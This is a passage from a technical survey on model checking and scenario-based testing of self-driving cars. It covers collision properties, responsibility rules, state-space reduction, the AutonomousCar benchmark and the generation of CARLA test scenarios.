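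Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then considered only futures without a collision and asked whether the car ought to see to it that no collision happens. This failed too, although it might seem true almost by definition. The car's own actions still don't guarantee that there is no collision, because the other driver has to cooperate. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a group task.

The result follows directly from letting another driver cause a collision at almost any time. That assumption is hard to dispute for a highway, though it doesn't account for how likely such drivers are. The result also shows that some of the highway collisions would have happened whatever the car did. A more cautious car would have avoided the collision that ends "Stay, stay, step", but both kinds violate the no-collision formula, so an ordinary counterexample doesn't show whether a collision was avoidable.

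To write a property that a useful car can satisfy, the engineer has to restrict the obstacles, hold the car responsible for only some collisions, or allow collisions while the car is stopped.

### Assumptions about the obstacles

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a specification as including both requirements on the system and assumptions about whatever affects the system but is outside its control. The property then has the form "if the obstacles behave in this way, the car never collides".

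A modeller can build the assumption into the model, as the LNT models do by letting obstacles enter only free cells or streets. This keeps the state space small, but a reader who sees only the formula won't know about it. Alternatively, the model can include the unwanted behaviour under a label of its own, and the formula can exclude it:

```
[ (not { STEP_INTO_CAR })* . { COLLISION ... } ] false
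```

This formula requires that no collision happens as long as nobody has stepped into the car. For the crossing, checking it gives the same result as restricting the pedestrian in the model. The assumption is now explicit in the formula, so an engineer can replace it without changing the model.

Safety and arrival may need different assumptions. The first car at the crossing avoids collisions if the pedestrian never walks into the car. Guaranteeing that the car arrives also requires assuming that the pedestrian eventually finishes crossing, which is itself a liveness property.

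### Assigning responsibility

Instead of restricting the pedestrian, the engineer can count only collisions that the car causes. The simplest rule blames whoever moved last. If the collision label also records who moved, the property becomes:

```
[ true* . { COLLISION ?who:String ?mover:String
              where mover = "CAR" } ] false
```

The first car at the crossing has this property even when the pedestrian is careless, because it never enters an occupied cell. But the rule is too lenient for real traffic, where a car that pulls out in front of a lorry is at fault even if the lorry makes the final move.

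Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division, gives more detailed rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list six:

1. Don't hit the car ahead from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give the right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if this is possible without causing another.
6. When changing lanes, there is no need to wait forever for a perfect gap.

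If every car followed the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there would be no accidents. RSS also specifies safe distances, which require a model with speeds and braking. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the distances and translated the wording of the rules into logic, but they found the fourth and fifth rules too vague to translate.

If the right-of-way rule only forbids taking the right of way, all the cars at a junction can obey it by waiting forever, like the cautious car at the crossing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added an obligation on the group of cars to let somebody go. Their first version of the prohibition would also have required a car that is sliding on a wet road and can't stop to make everyone else give way, which is beyond its control. In the version they adopted, each car must see to it that it doesn't proceed without the right of way.

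Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object that RSS requires a self-driving car to consider only possible accidents between itself and another vehicle. Suppose the car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind does the same, and a third car crashes into that driver. The self-driving car contributed to the accident, but it is not responsible under RSS because it hit nobody. In their logic, a car has facilitated an accident if it could have refrained from doing so and deliberately did not. They conclude that RSS permits something it shouldn't and needs refinement.

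Existing traffic rules don't settle every case either, because they can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car that meets a badly parked vehicle on a road in Singapore. One official handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing the solid double white line in the middle of the road. If the lane is too narrow to follow both rules, a property that requires both would rule out passing, so whoever writes it has to decide which rule takes precedence.

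### Passive safety

Passive safety is the guarantee that the car is never moving when a collision occurs. It requires no judgement about who caused the collision. If the label records the car's speed, the formula is:

```
[ true* . { COLLISION ?who:String ?speed:Nat
              where speed > 0 } ] false
```

The first car at the crossing is not passively safe when the pedestrian is careless. Cell 3 is always free, so the car never stops in cell 2, and the pedestrian walks into it while it is moving. The cautious car is passively safe because it never collides. In the published LNT models, passive safety is equivalent to the no-collision formula, since these models record a collision only when the car moves.

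A car can satisfy passive safety and still behave badly. For example, it can stop on a railway crossing and be hit by a train, or stop across a cycle path just before a cyclist arrives. To exclude such cases, an engineer needs another property that restricts where the car may stop.

Passive safety still requires assumptions about obstacles. The car must detect an obstacle early enough to stop before any impact, which depends on how fast obstacles can approach and how far away the car can detect them. If a pedestrian can appear directly in front of a moving car, neither passive safety nor full collision avoidance can be guaranteed.

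### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

An assumption can be so strong that it removes the danger. The proof is then correct but vacuous, because it doesn't depend on anything the car does. Suppose a modeller assumes that a cautious pedestrian never steps onto the road while the car is within two cells of the crossing. The crossing is at cell 2, so all five cells of the road are within that distance and the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. The model shrinks to five states in a row, and the no-collision formula holds.

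One way to detect this is to replace the car with one that never brakes. Under the assumption about two cells, this car also passes, so we can't learn anything about braking from the proof. Under the milder assumption that the pedestrian never steps into an occupied cell, it fails after two ticks. If the pedestrian's moves are "stay, step", the car drives into cell 2 just after the pedestrian has entered. The original proof for the first car therefore depends on that car's ability to wait.

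The formula can also hold because the model or the label is wrong. If two processes wait for different actions and the model gets stuck at the start, no collision is reachable. The formula also holds if someone types `COLISION` in it, because that label never occurs. The published LNT material uses both `ARRIVED` and `ARRIVAL`, which could cause the same mistake in a formula about arrivals. Contradictory assumptions are just as harmful. If no run satisfies all of them, it is trivially true that every run satisfying them is free of collisions, however the car drives.

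Two quick checks catch many of these errors. The first is to check the formula `< true* . { ARRIVAL } > true`, which holds if the car can reach its destination in at least one run. The second is to run the no-collision formula on a configuration with a known collision, to confirm that the formula can fail. Neither check would have exposed the assumption about two cells, since the car arrives and the formula is sound. To expose that assumption, the engineer has to change the car or confirm that it must wait in at least one run.

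Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also got vacuous results in their highway study. They checked whether the car had permission to merge assertively, meaning that it need not always wait for another driver to grant the right of way. The program found that it did. But in every run from the state they examined, the car waited for the right of way, so it could never use this permission, and the result would have been the same whatever values they had assigned to the futures.

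They then modified the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. No collision was now reachable from many states, so the obligation never to collide held trivially there. In the state next to the collision, however, the car could choose whether to yield. They had given yielding a high value, which made it the only optimal action, so the car had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, the obligation disappeared.

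## How fast the number of situations grows, and how it is kept manageable

The crossing in the previous section has only ten states because it has a single pedestrian who takes at most two steps. With several obstacles that move freely, the number of states soon exceeds what a computer can store. Some remedies merge equivalent situations, which leaves the answer unchanged. Others forbid some moves, which can hide a collision.

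### Move sequences and states

If k obstacles each choose among five moves at every tick (up, down, left, right or stay), there are 5^(kt) possible sequences of moves over t ticks. For two obstacles and ten ticks, this is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

The checker merges sequences that lead to the same state. On a map of ten by ten cells, two obstacles can occupy at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of cells. Ten ticks, plus the start, give at most 11 × 10,000 = 110,000 combinations of time and place. Each extra tick multiplies the number of sequences by 25 but adds at most 10,000 combinations, while each extra obstacle multiplies the maximum number of combinations by 100. Merging therefore removes the exponential growth over time, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of obstacles.

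A finer map increases the number of situations for the same reason. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, so the limit for a car and two obstacles rises by a factor of 4³ = 64.

In the LNT models, a state records positions, remaining moves, waiting messages and, in the perception model, the scanner's last report. Marsso and colleagues included a switch that turns off the computation of the perception grid. The car doesn't use the grid, so turning it off can't change whether the car collides, but it lets the checker merge states that differ only in an earlier scan.

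### Measured sizes

For the control model with two obstacles, each with one random move, Marsso and colleagues generated 59,781 states and 179,884 transitions in about a minute on a laptop. The perception model with two obstacles has a more detailed map but only 27,168 states and 50,719 transitions. This is probably because its actors take turns, whereas the control model's components exchange messages in many different orders. On average, three transitions leave each state of the control model and fewer than two leave each state of the perception model.

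Horel and colleagues measured ten configurations of the perception model. The table gives the number of states after minimisation, which merges equivalent states. The time and memory figures cover both generating and minimising the model.

| Configuration | Moving obstacles | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 1 | 258 | 10 s | 0.7 GB |
| Highway | 2 | 1,277 | 13 s | 0.6 GB |
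| Crossroads, four variants | 2 | 1,848 to 4,860 | 16 to 24 s | 0.7 GB |
| Near misses | 3 | 18,359 | 4 min | 0.8 GB |
| Crossroads, random moves, car makes 7 moves | 2 | 111,401 | 23 min | 3.7 GB |
| Crossroads, random moves, car makes 11 moves | 2 | 144,045 | 29 min | 4.5 GB |
| Stationary car | 3 | 345,166 | 2 h 5 min | 14.8 GB |

With the same map and the same number of obstacles, random moves raise the number of states from at most 4,860 to 111,401. The number of states also depends on how many moves the obstacles make. The configurations with near misses and with a stationary car both have three obstacles, but the obstacles make 12 moves in total in one configuration and 23 in the other, which has 19 times as many states.

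Increasing the car's moves from 7 to 11 raises the number of states by only 29 percent. A run ends when the car has finished its moves, so the extra moves give the obstacles more time. The small increase is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which each extra tick adds states instead of multiplying them.

### Adding one obstacle at a time

These configurations differ in several respects, so they don't show how much a single extra obstacle increases the number of situations. In *AutonomousCar*, Muller and Garavel (2022) varied only the number of moving obstacles, from one to ten. They published the results as a benchmark for the Model Checking Contest, an annual comparison of model checkers.

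The contest uses Petri nets, which consist of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. The number of tokens in each place, called a marking, serves as the state. Muller and Garavel used CADP to translate the LNT model into a Petri net with variables, and then removed everything to do with data. They did this once before the compiler optimised the net and once after.

| Moving obstacles | Markings, optimised | Growth | Markings, not optimised | Growth |
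|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | | 117,338 | |
| 2 | 2,314 | × 10.2 | 4.05 × 10⁶ | × 34.5 |
| 3 | 22,521 | × 9.7 | 1.44 × 10⁸ | × 35.7 |
| 4 | 206,492 | × 9.2 | 4.91 × 10⁹ | × 34.0 |
| 5 | 1.80 × 10⁶ | × 8.7 | 1.58 × 10¹¹ | × 32.2 |
| 6 | 1.52 × 10⁷ | × 8.4 | 4.86 × 10¹² | × 30.8 |
| 7 | 1.24 × 10⁸ | × 8.2 | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ | × 29.7 |
| 8 | 9.93 × 10⁸ | × 8.0 | 4.16 × 10¹⁵ | × 28.8 |
| 9 | 7.81 × 10⁹ | × 7.9 | 1.17 × 10¹⁷ | × 28.2 |
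| 10 | 6.07 × 10¹⁰ | × 7.8 | 3.24 × 10¹⁸ | × 27.6 |

Each extra obstacle multiplies the number of markings by about 8 to 10 in the optimised version and by 28 to 36 in the unoptimised one. These factors are close to the number of places that an obstacle adds to the net, which is 8 with optimisation and about 34 without. The places correspond to points in the obstacle's program, such as waiting for the map or reporting a position. The obstacles run largely independently, so almost every combination of these points can occur.

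With ten obstacles, the unoptimised version has about 50 million times as many markings as the optimised one, although both describe the same system. The difference comes entirely from intermediate steps that the compiler can remove. At eight bytes per marking, 16 GB of memory holds two billion markings, which is enough to list all markings for eight obstacles in the optimised version but only for three in the unoptimised one.

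The net also grows quickly. The optimised version has exactly 2^N + 8N² + 8N + 17 transitions for N obstacles. The 2^N term probably comes from the joint step in which all the obstacles receive the current map. Each obstacle is either still moving or finished, and the net needs a separate transition for each of the 2^N combinations.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Removing the data also removed the guards, the conditions that decide which branch a process takes. In the LNT model, the map manager performs `COLLISION` only if the car has entered a cell that contains an obstacle. The Petri net lacks this condition, so it can take the collision branch after any move of the car and can't show whether the car collides. The marking counts measure only the combinations of program points that the processes can reach with the data and guards removed.

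They aren't a reliable estimate of the full model's size either. Because the net has no guards, it can reach combinations that the full model rules out. But it also treats all situations with the same program points as one, even when the car and the obstacles are in different places.

The contest doesn't add a question about collisions. Amat, Amparore and colleagues explain in *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest* that few models come with their own properties, so the organisers generate random formulas each year. In a separate category, tools must compute four numbers for each net: the number of markings, the number of transitions between them, the most tokens in any one place and the most tokens overall. AutonomousCar was still listed in the Model Checking Contest's *Models for 2025* (2025).

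The contest of June 2026 had 147 models in 1,953 variants, according to *Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026). Each tool had 16 GB of memory and at most an hour per run. In the state-space category, tools had to compute four numbers about each variant's state space. A tool called tedd computed the most, 5,490, which is about 70 percent of the total. It was the only competitor to find 2,085 of them. Only 20 of the variants are AutonomousCar nets, so these totals mainly show how well tools handle large state spaces in general.

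### Which reductions preserve the answer

If a reduction only discards behaviours, any collision the checker finds in the reduced model is also possible in the full model. But the checker may miss a collision among the discarded behaviours. If a reduction only merges equivalent behaviours, the result holds for the full model whether or not the checker finds a collision.

| Method | Effect on behaviours | Does "no collision" hold for the unreduced model? |
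|---|---|---|
| One move per actor and tick | Discards runs in which one actor gets ahead of the others | Not necessarily |
| Fixed order within a tick | Keeps one order of moves | Only if the order makes no difference |
| Restricting random moves far from the car | Discards moves | Not necessarily |
| Partial-order reduction | Merges equivalent orders of actions | Yes |
| Strong bisimulation minimisation | Merges equivalent states | Yes |
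| On-the-fly search | Keeps all behaviours, but stops at the first collision | Yes, if the search finishes |
| Symbolic representation | Keeps all behaviours and stores them compactly | Yes |
| Compositional construction | Merges equivalent states of each part | Yes |
| Symmetry reduction | Merges states that differ only in which of several identical obstacles is where | Yes |

### The scheduler and its fixed order

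In the perception model, a process called `SCHEDULER` divides time into periods. In each period, it makes every actor take one turn and then performs the action `TICK`. An obstacle may use its turn to stay where it is. Without the scheduler, the checker would also explore runs in which a pedestrian crosses the whole road before the car has moved. Discarding such runs is an assumption about relative speeds, which is reasonable if the modeller has chosen each actor's speed well.

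The scheduler also fixes the order in which the actors move. In the published example, the pedestrian moves first, then the other vehicle, then the car. Without a fixed order, the three actors could move in 3! = 6 orders per tick, which gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences over ten ticks. Fixing the order also reduces the number of states, though by less. If the actors can move in any order, any subset of them may already have moved at a given moment, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities, compared with four under a fixed order. For ten obstacles and a car, fixing the order reduces the number of possibilities from 2,048 to 12.

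Marsso and colleagues describe the orders that the scheduler removes as equivalent. This is true as long as the obstacles don't block each other. But each obstacle receives an updated map before it moves and won't enter an occupied cell, so the order matters when one obstacle tries to enter a cell that another is leaving.

For example, a vehicle is in the cell directly in front of the car, and a pedestrian stands beside that cell. In the next period, the vehicle and the car each drive one cell north, and the pedestrian tries to step into the cell that the vehicle is leaving. The pedestrian moves first, finds the cell occupied and stays put. The vehicle then drives on and the car takes its place, without a collision. If the vehicle moved first, the pedestrian would step in behind it and the car would hit the pedestrian, but the model checker misses this collision because the fixed order always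 has the pedestrian move first.

A modeller could avoid the problem by letting the obstacles move in any order and keeping only the car's turn last, but this adds states. Partial-order reduction explores fewer states. It skips one order of two actions only if the tool can establish that they are independent, meaning that neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same state. The tool also must not postpone an action forever or skip an order that could affect whether the property being checked holds.

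The Model Checking Contest (2025) listed the techniques reported for each tool. These included partial-order methods for checking formulas in Tapaal and ITS-Tools. No such methods were reported for counting states, where leaving out states would give a wrong count.

### Keeping random obstacles near the car

Another process, `RESTRAND` (short for "restraining random"), limits the random moves of distant obstacles. An obstacle inside the five-by-five block that the scanner covers, at most two cells from the car both horizontally and vertically, can make any of its five usual moves. Outside that block, it has only one choice, which is to move toward the car along the axis on which they are farther apart.

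Marsso and colleagues wanted obstacles that the scanner could perceive, so the restriction made sense for them, but it excludes too many situations for a proof of safety. Standing still is no longer allowed, so a pedestrian three cells away can't wait at the kerb and step out when the car arrives. The proof would therefore not cover a common kind of accident in which the pedestrian starts late.

The published code also contains an error that can stop the whole model. The check for whether an obstacle may move down the map uses the horizontal distance to the car instead of the vertical one. For example, if the car is in column 6, row 9, and an obstacle with a random move is in column 7, row 5, the obstacle should move down towards the car. The check fails because the car is to the obstacle's left, and no other direction is allowed. The scheduler waits for the obstacle's move, so nothing else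 can move, and any collision that would have followed is unreachable. The deadlock formula from the previous section would reveal the problem. The published example doesn't trigger the error because it has no random moves.

### Merging equivalent states

Minimisation merges all strongly bisimilar states, meaning those that can keep matching each other's steps. A common algorithm starts with all states in one group. It splits a group whenever some of its members can perform an action that leads to a particular group and others can't, and stops when no more splits are possible.

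Minimisation reduces the model of the crossing with the careful pedestrian from 10 states and 11 transitions to 5 states and 5 transitions. Suppose that a move into cell 4 is labelled `ARRIVAL` and every other tick is labelled `STEP`. The algorithm first separates the states in which the car has arrived, because they have no outgoing transitions, and the states in cell 3, because only they have `ARRIVAL` as the next action. It then separates the states in cell 2, which can step into the group for cell 3, and finally the states in cell 1 from the initial state. This leaves one state for each cell of the road. Four of the transitions lead from one cell to the next, and the fifth leads from cell 1 back to itself because the car may have to wait there.

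The pedestrian's position has disappeared because it no longer affects which labels can follow. It would matter if the pedestrian were careless. When the car is in cell 2, a careless pedestrian on the kerb can still walk into it, but one on the far side can't. Only the first situation has an outgoing `COLLISION`, so the algorithm keeps the two situations separate. Strong bisimulation preserves the truth of every formula about the labels, including the no-collision formula and the formulas about arrival.

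Minimisation reduced the control model from 59,781 to 13,305 states and the perception model from 27,168 to 14,595. Some of the merged states may reflect only how the modeller wrote the code. In Garavel's study of the Algorand protocol, five versions of the same model had between 20,665 and 24,599 states for a network of four honest nodes, but all five had 12,059 after minimisation.

The labels limit which states the algorithm can merge. The map manager sends out the whole map as part of a label, so two states about to send different maps can't be equivalent. An engineer interested only in collisions can first hide the other labels, turning them all into the same internal action. Horel and colleagues hid the labels that their tests didn't need before reducing the model. Hiding doesn't change whether a collision is reachable. A formula about arrival needs more care, because some weaker equivalences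 that skip internal actions also ignore endless loops of them.

The tool must normally generate the full state space before minimising it, so minimisation comes too late to keep the search from running out of memory. It mainly speeds up later analyses of the same model.

### Searching without storing everything

An on-the-fly search may find a collision within seconds if it is close to the initial state, even in a model that would take hours to generate completely. If no collision is reachable, the search has to visit every state, and the only saving is that it doesn't have to store the transitions.

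A good search order helps find collisions sooner. *Models for the dynamic exploration of the state spaces of autonomous vehicles* describes timed models in which every agent follows a regular schedule. The state space then has layers, and the search can use heuristics to choose which states in each layer to follow first. If the tool never returns to the less promising states, the search is no longer exhaustive.

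Symbolic representation saves memory even when no collision exists. A decision diagram describes a set of states as a graph that branches on one part of the state at a time and stores identical continuations only once. Suppose ten obstacles can each independently be at any of eight points in their programs. A list of all combinations has 8¹⁰ entries, more than a billion. The diagram needs only ten nodes in a row, because each obstacle's possibilities are the same whatever the others are doing.

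Decision diagrams let the CADP tool CÆSAR.BDD count the 3.24 × 10¹⁸ markings of the largest AutonomousCar net. Listing them at a million per second would take about 100,000 years. The tool tedd, which won the state-space category of the contest in 2025, also uses decision diagrams. The full driving models are probably less suited to this method, because the positions of the obstacles depend on each other. If no two obstacles may share a cell, the diagram has to record which cells are taken.

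### Building the model from smaller parts

Compositional construction applies minimisation before the state space becomes too large. The tool generates the LTS of each process separately, minimises it, combines it with another and minimises the result again. The final model is equivalent to the one direct construction would produce, because replacing a process with a strongly bisimilar one doesn't change the behaviour of the whole.

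A process on its own may have far more states than it has in the complete model. An obstacle in the perception model receives the entire map and must accept any possible map. Even if each of the 100 cells could only be empty or contain the car or an obstacle, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible maps, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Almost none of these occur, but the tool can't determine this without examining the rest of the model. The modeller would have to describe which maps are possible, or change the model so that the obstacle checks only whether the next cell is free. The control model sends mostly streets and short lists, but the tool still needs information about which lists can occur.

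Symmetry can further reduce the number of states when several obstacles are identical. If two pedestrians have the same speed and the same moves left, swapping them doesn't affect whether the car hits somebody. The checker can then treat both arrangements as one state, and with k identical obstacles it can merge up to k! arrangements. Garavel used a related idea to simplify the Algorand model, in which a node's number doesn't affect its behaviour. The published driving model doesn't have this symmetry, because its scheduler identifies obstacles by name and always moves them in the same order.

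## Turning reachable collisions into tests for a driving simulator

A model in which the car can collide fails the no-collision formula, but testers can still use it. Each path from the initial state to a collision is a list of moves that a simulator can replay with real driving software in the car. A model checker normally stops after returning one such path, but testers want many different ones.

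Developers usually write test scenarios by hand or generate them at random. Horel and colleagues point out that random scenarios take little effort to produce but often repeat each other, while handwritten ones take a long time and still leave gaps. Random generation also tends to miss rare coincidences. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open autopilots. These would have been hard to find with random simulation because they depend on precise positions and speeds.

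Horel and colleagues' 2022 method generates scenarios from the LNT perception model and runs them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The tester supplies a configuration and a test purpose, which describes the event the tests must reach. Someone has to write the model and set up the matching scene in CARLA, with the help of shared libraries, but the remaining steps are automatic.

### Finding every path to an event

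A test purpose is a small automaton. The one for hitting a pedestrian has two states and two transitions:

```
state 0  -- COLLISION !PEDESTRIAN -->  state 1
state 1  -- ACCEPT -->                 state 1
```

All other actions leave the automaton in state 0, so the purpose accepts any sequence of moves that ends in a collision with the pedestrian.

TESTOR, an on-the-fly test generator built on CADP, runs this automaton in step with the model. It keeps only the states from which `ACCEPT` is reachable. The result is the complete test graph, which contains every path to the event.

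For the crossing with the careless pedestrian, these are the three states that the backward computation removed when it evaluated the no-collision formula. The complete test graph is therefore a single path, "stay, stay, step".

Horel and colleagues use four purposes: a collision with a pedestrian, a collision with another car, arrival without a collision, and the LiDAR detecting an obstacle right next to the car. They suggest that testers could also derive purposes from accident data or from safety standards such as ISO 26262.

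### Covering transitions and covering paths

A complete test graph can contain far too many paths to run, so Horel and colleagues extract a test suite, a set of test cases that together use every transition of the graph at least once.

Covering every transition is much weaker than covering every path. Suppose a car passes ten parked vans in a row, each on the left or on the right, and returns to the same lane after each one. The graph has 20 transitions and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Two test cases cover all the transitions if the car always passes on the left in one and always on the right in the other. Neither would reveal a fault that appears only when the car passes one van on the left and the next on the right.

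Merging paths that lead to the same state loses nothing in the model, but real driving software keeps information that the model doesn't. For example, its object tracker may still hold a wrong estimate from three seconds ago, so two paths to the same model state can leave the software in different conditions. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the test cases cover "all possible executions" exercising a feature. That describes the complete test graph, but the extracted suite is guaranteed only to cover every transition.

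### One pedestrian collision from start to finish

The example is one of the crossroads configurations, in which a pedestrian crosses the path of the car and another vehicle.

1. CADP generates the model, which has 4,860 states after minimisation.
2. The tester marks the actors' moves as inputs, which control the simulation, and the other actions that the tests need as outputs, which only report on it. The tester hides all remaining labels.
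3. TESTOR combines the model with the test purpose above. The complete test graph has 177 states and 338 transitions, and computing it takes three seconds.
4. A second program extracts 48 test cases, with 38 states each on average. This takes about 11 minutes.
5. A script reads each test case line by line and writes a file with the actors' starting positions and their moves.
6. A Python program turns the file into a behaviour tree and uses it to send commands to CARLA.

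One of the 48 test cases ends like this, with the values in the labels left out:

```
TICK
CAR_MOVE
WALKER_MOVE
OBSTACLE_MOVE
TICK
CAR_MOVE
COLLISION
PASS
```

A behaviour tree has commands at its leaves, and its inner nodes determine whether the commands below them run in sequence or in parallel. All moves between two `TICK` actions go under one parallel node, and the parallel nodes go under a single sequence node. In the last full period of the example, the car, the pedestrian and the other vehicle move at the same time, and then the car makes one more move and hits the pedestrian.

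`PASS` means that the scenario has reached the event named in the test purpose. Here that event is the accident, so `PASS` does not mean that the car drove well.

The first simulations looked unrealistic because the actors made separate, jerky moves. Horel and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model, which allows only one action at a time. They added the scheduler, whose `TICK` actions show which moves CARLA can carry out together. The grid also caused jerky motion, because actors in the model jump from cell to cell. The translation now treats the cells as waypoints, and PID controllers steer each actor through them. These controllers correct an actor's course at every simulation step, using the current deviation, its sum over time and its rate of change.

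The behaviour tree also controls the car's moves, which is enough for testing perception software but means a route planner can't affect the outcome. To test a planner, the engineer has to remove the car's commands from the tree. The planner may then brake earlier than scripted, so the car never meets the pedestrian.

### 9,700 scenarios from ten configurations

Horel and colleagues combined ten configurations with their four purposes to form 14 pairs. The times below are for extracting the test suite. Computing the complete test graph took three or four seconds for each pair.

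| Configuration | Purpose | Transitions in test graph | Test cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | Collision with car | 64 | 8 | 2 min |
| T-junction | Arrival | 453 | 71 | 17 min |
| Highway | Collision with car | 118 | 3 | 1 s |
| Highway | Arrival | 2,197 | 312 | 1 h 12 min |
| Crossroads 1 | Collision with pedestrian | 338 | 48 | 11 min |
| Crossroads 2 | Collision with pedestrian | 396 | 55 | 13 min |
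| Crossroads 3 | Collision with pedestrian | 923 | 110 | 26 min |
| Crossroads 4 | Collision with pedestrian | 580 | 87 | 20 min |
| Near misses | LiDAR | 4,459 | 688 | 2 h 46 min |
| Near misses | Arrival | 36,403 | 3,603 | 14 h |
| Stationary car | LiDAR | 10,210 | 1,294 | 5 h 11 min |
| Random moves, 7 car moves | LiDAR | 4,805 | 981 | 3 h 55 min |
| Random moves, 11 car moves | Collision with pedestrian | 5,970 | 1,668 | 6 h 42 min |
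| Random moves, 11 car moves | Collision with car | 3,680 | 772 | 3 h 7 min |

Extracting all 9,700 test cases took about 38 hours. Every suite except the highway collisions took about 14 seconds per test case, so extraction time grows with the number of tests and depends little on the size of the model.

Only 2,751 of the test cases, or 28 percent, end in a collision. In every test in the largest suite, the car arrives safely, but traffic comes very close to it. These tests help find false alarms, such as when the software brakes for a cyclist who has already passed.

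Most other generators start from one scenario with adjustable parameters, such as the speed and distance at which a car cuts in, and search for values that cause an accident. The Grenoble method varies the sequence of moves instead, but it can't fine-tune a position within a grid cell. That limitation matters if serious defects depend on exact distances and speeds, as the tests of the four open autopilots suggest. The two approaches complement each other, and Horel and colleagues propose using their scenarios as starting points for a parameter search.

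The experiment measured how many scenarios the method can produce. Horel and colleagues do not report how any perception or driving software performed in those scenarios.

### Checking the output of a collision-risk estimator

The Grenoble group later used generated scenarios to test CMCDOT (Conditional Monte Carlo Dense Occupancy Tracker), perception software that estimates, among other things, how likely the car is to collide. The software computes probabilities from a huge range of possible sensor readings, which makes an exhaustive search infeasible, so the group checks recordings of its output.

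CARLA's simulated sensors feed CMCDOT while a scenario runs. A logger records CMCDOT's risk estimates and the simulated collisions. The recording is a trace, a sequence of states without branches, so a model checker can evaluate temporal logic formulas on it without state explosion. The group then analyses the results statistically across many traces.

A tester might require, for example, that the estimated risk exceed 50 percent at least one second before every collision. A trace that violates this requirement contains a missed warning. False alarms are harder to define. If the estimate rises to 60 percent and the pedestrian then avoids the collision by jumping back, the estimate may still have been right.

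Ideally, when the estimated risk of collision is 60 percent, a collision would follow about 60 percent of the time. Generated scenarios can't show whether this holds in real traffic, because the share of collisions in a test suite depends on the test purposes and on how many test cases it takes to cover the graph, not on how often pedestrians step out in front of cars. The suites are better for showing when the warning comes too late.

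A tester can also compare the perception system's output directly with the truth. *Validation of the Perception Components of Autonomous Vehicles* (Horel, 2022) proposes metrics for the grids of occupied cells and velocities that such a system produces, and for its predictions. The metrics take into account which parts of the scene the sensors could observe, so the system needn't report a pedestrian hidden behind a building. The project also includes running critical scenarios at Transpolis, a test centre for self-driving cars, where software inserts virtual obstacles into the LiDAR data of a real moving car, so hitting one of these obstacles endangers nobody.

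### Using probabilities to decide which tests to run

Simulating 9,700 scenarios would take almost a week even at one minute per run, and running them on a test track would take far longer. In their 2025 paper on assessing test scenarios, Horel and colleagues use probabilistic model checking to balance coverage against testing effort. They start from situations common in accident statistics and compare variations by probability of collision, probability of arrival and duration.

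These probabilities apply to a whole configuration, because a single fixed sequence of moves either ends in a collision or doesn't. The probabilistic model replaces each nondeterministic choice, such as whether the pedestrian stays or steps, with a probability for each option. The probabilities of all options in a state add up to 1.

For the crossing with the careless pedestrian, let p be the probability of a step at each tick, and let C(s) be the probability of an eventual collision from state s. The checker works backwards:

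- C(2, kerb) = p, because a step at this point is a collision and otherwise the car gets past.
- C(1, kerb) = (1 − p) · p, because the pedestrian must first stay where they are.
- C(0, kerb) = (1 − p)² · p, because the pedestrian must stay twice and then step.

The same kind of calculation gives the average duration. Here are the results for the original car and for the cautious car, which waits until the pedestrian has reached the far side:

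| Car | p | Collision | Arrival | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 4.9 ticks |
| Original | 0.1 | 8.1% | 91.9% | 5.7 ticks |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 6 ticks |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 22 ticks |

A tester who wants collisions with the original car should choose the pedestrian with p = 0.5, who causes more of them in less time. The collision probability peaks at about 15 percent when p = 1/3, then falls as the pedestrian becomes more eager to cross, because the pedestrian usually steps out early enough for the car to wait.

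The nondeterministic model allows the cautious car to wait forever. If the pedestrian instead has the same chance of stepping at every tick, an endless wait is still possible but has probability zero, so the car arrives with probability 1. Someone waiting for a bus doesn't behave like that, so this result depends much more on the assumed probabilities than on the car.

The probabilities have to come from outside the model, for example from recordings of real traffic or an expert's estimate. Accident statistics can show which situations often lead to crashes, but they don't provide p on their own because they leave out pedestrians who waited at the kerb. If the modeller has no data and assumes all moves are equally likely, the results can still help to compare similar configurations, but they aren't accident rates.

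### Letting the driving software control the car

VIVAS, a framework from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, leaves the car's moves out of the test script. It began in a project for the European Space Agency, and Goyal, Griggio and colleagues first applied it to driving. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta extended it and tested four AI driving agents in CARLA.

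The model, written for nuXmv, contains three cars on a three-lane highway. The tested car stays in the middle lane and brakes when it comes too close to a car ahead. The checker controls the other two, which can accelerate, brake and change lanes within physical limits but cannot hit another car. Each step lasts one second.

To obtain a scenario, VIVAS asks the checker to prove that the scenario is impossible:

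¬F (car1 = A₁ ∧ car2 = A₂ ∧ X F (car1 = B₁ ∧ car2 = B₂))

F means "at some point" and X means "in the next step". A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ are positions in a three-by-three grid around the tested car. The formula is true if the other cars never take up arrangement A and later arrangement B. If they can, the counterexample shows how and becomes the test.

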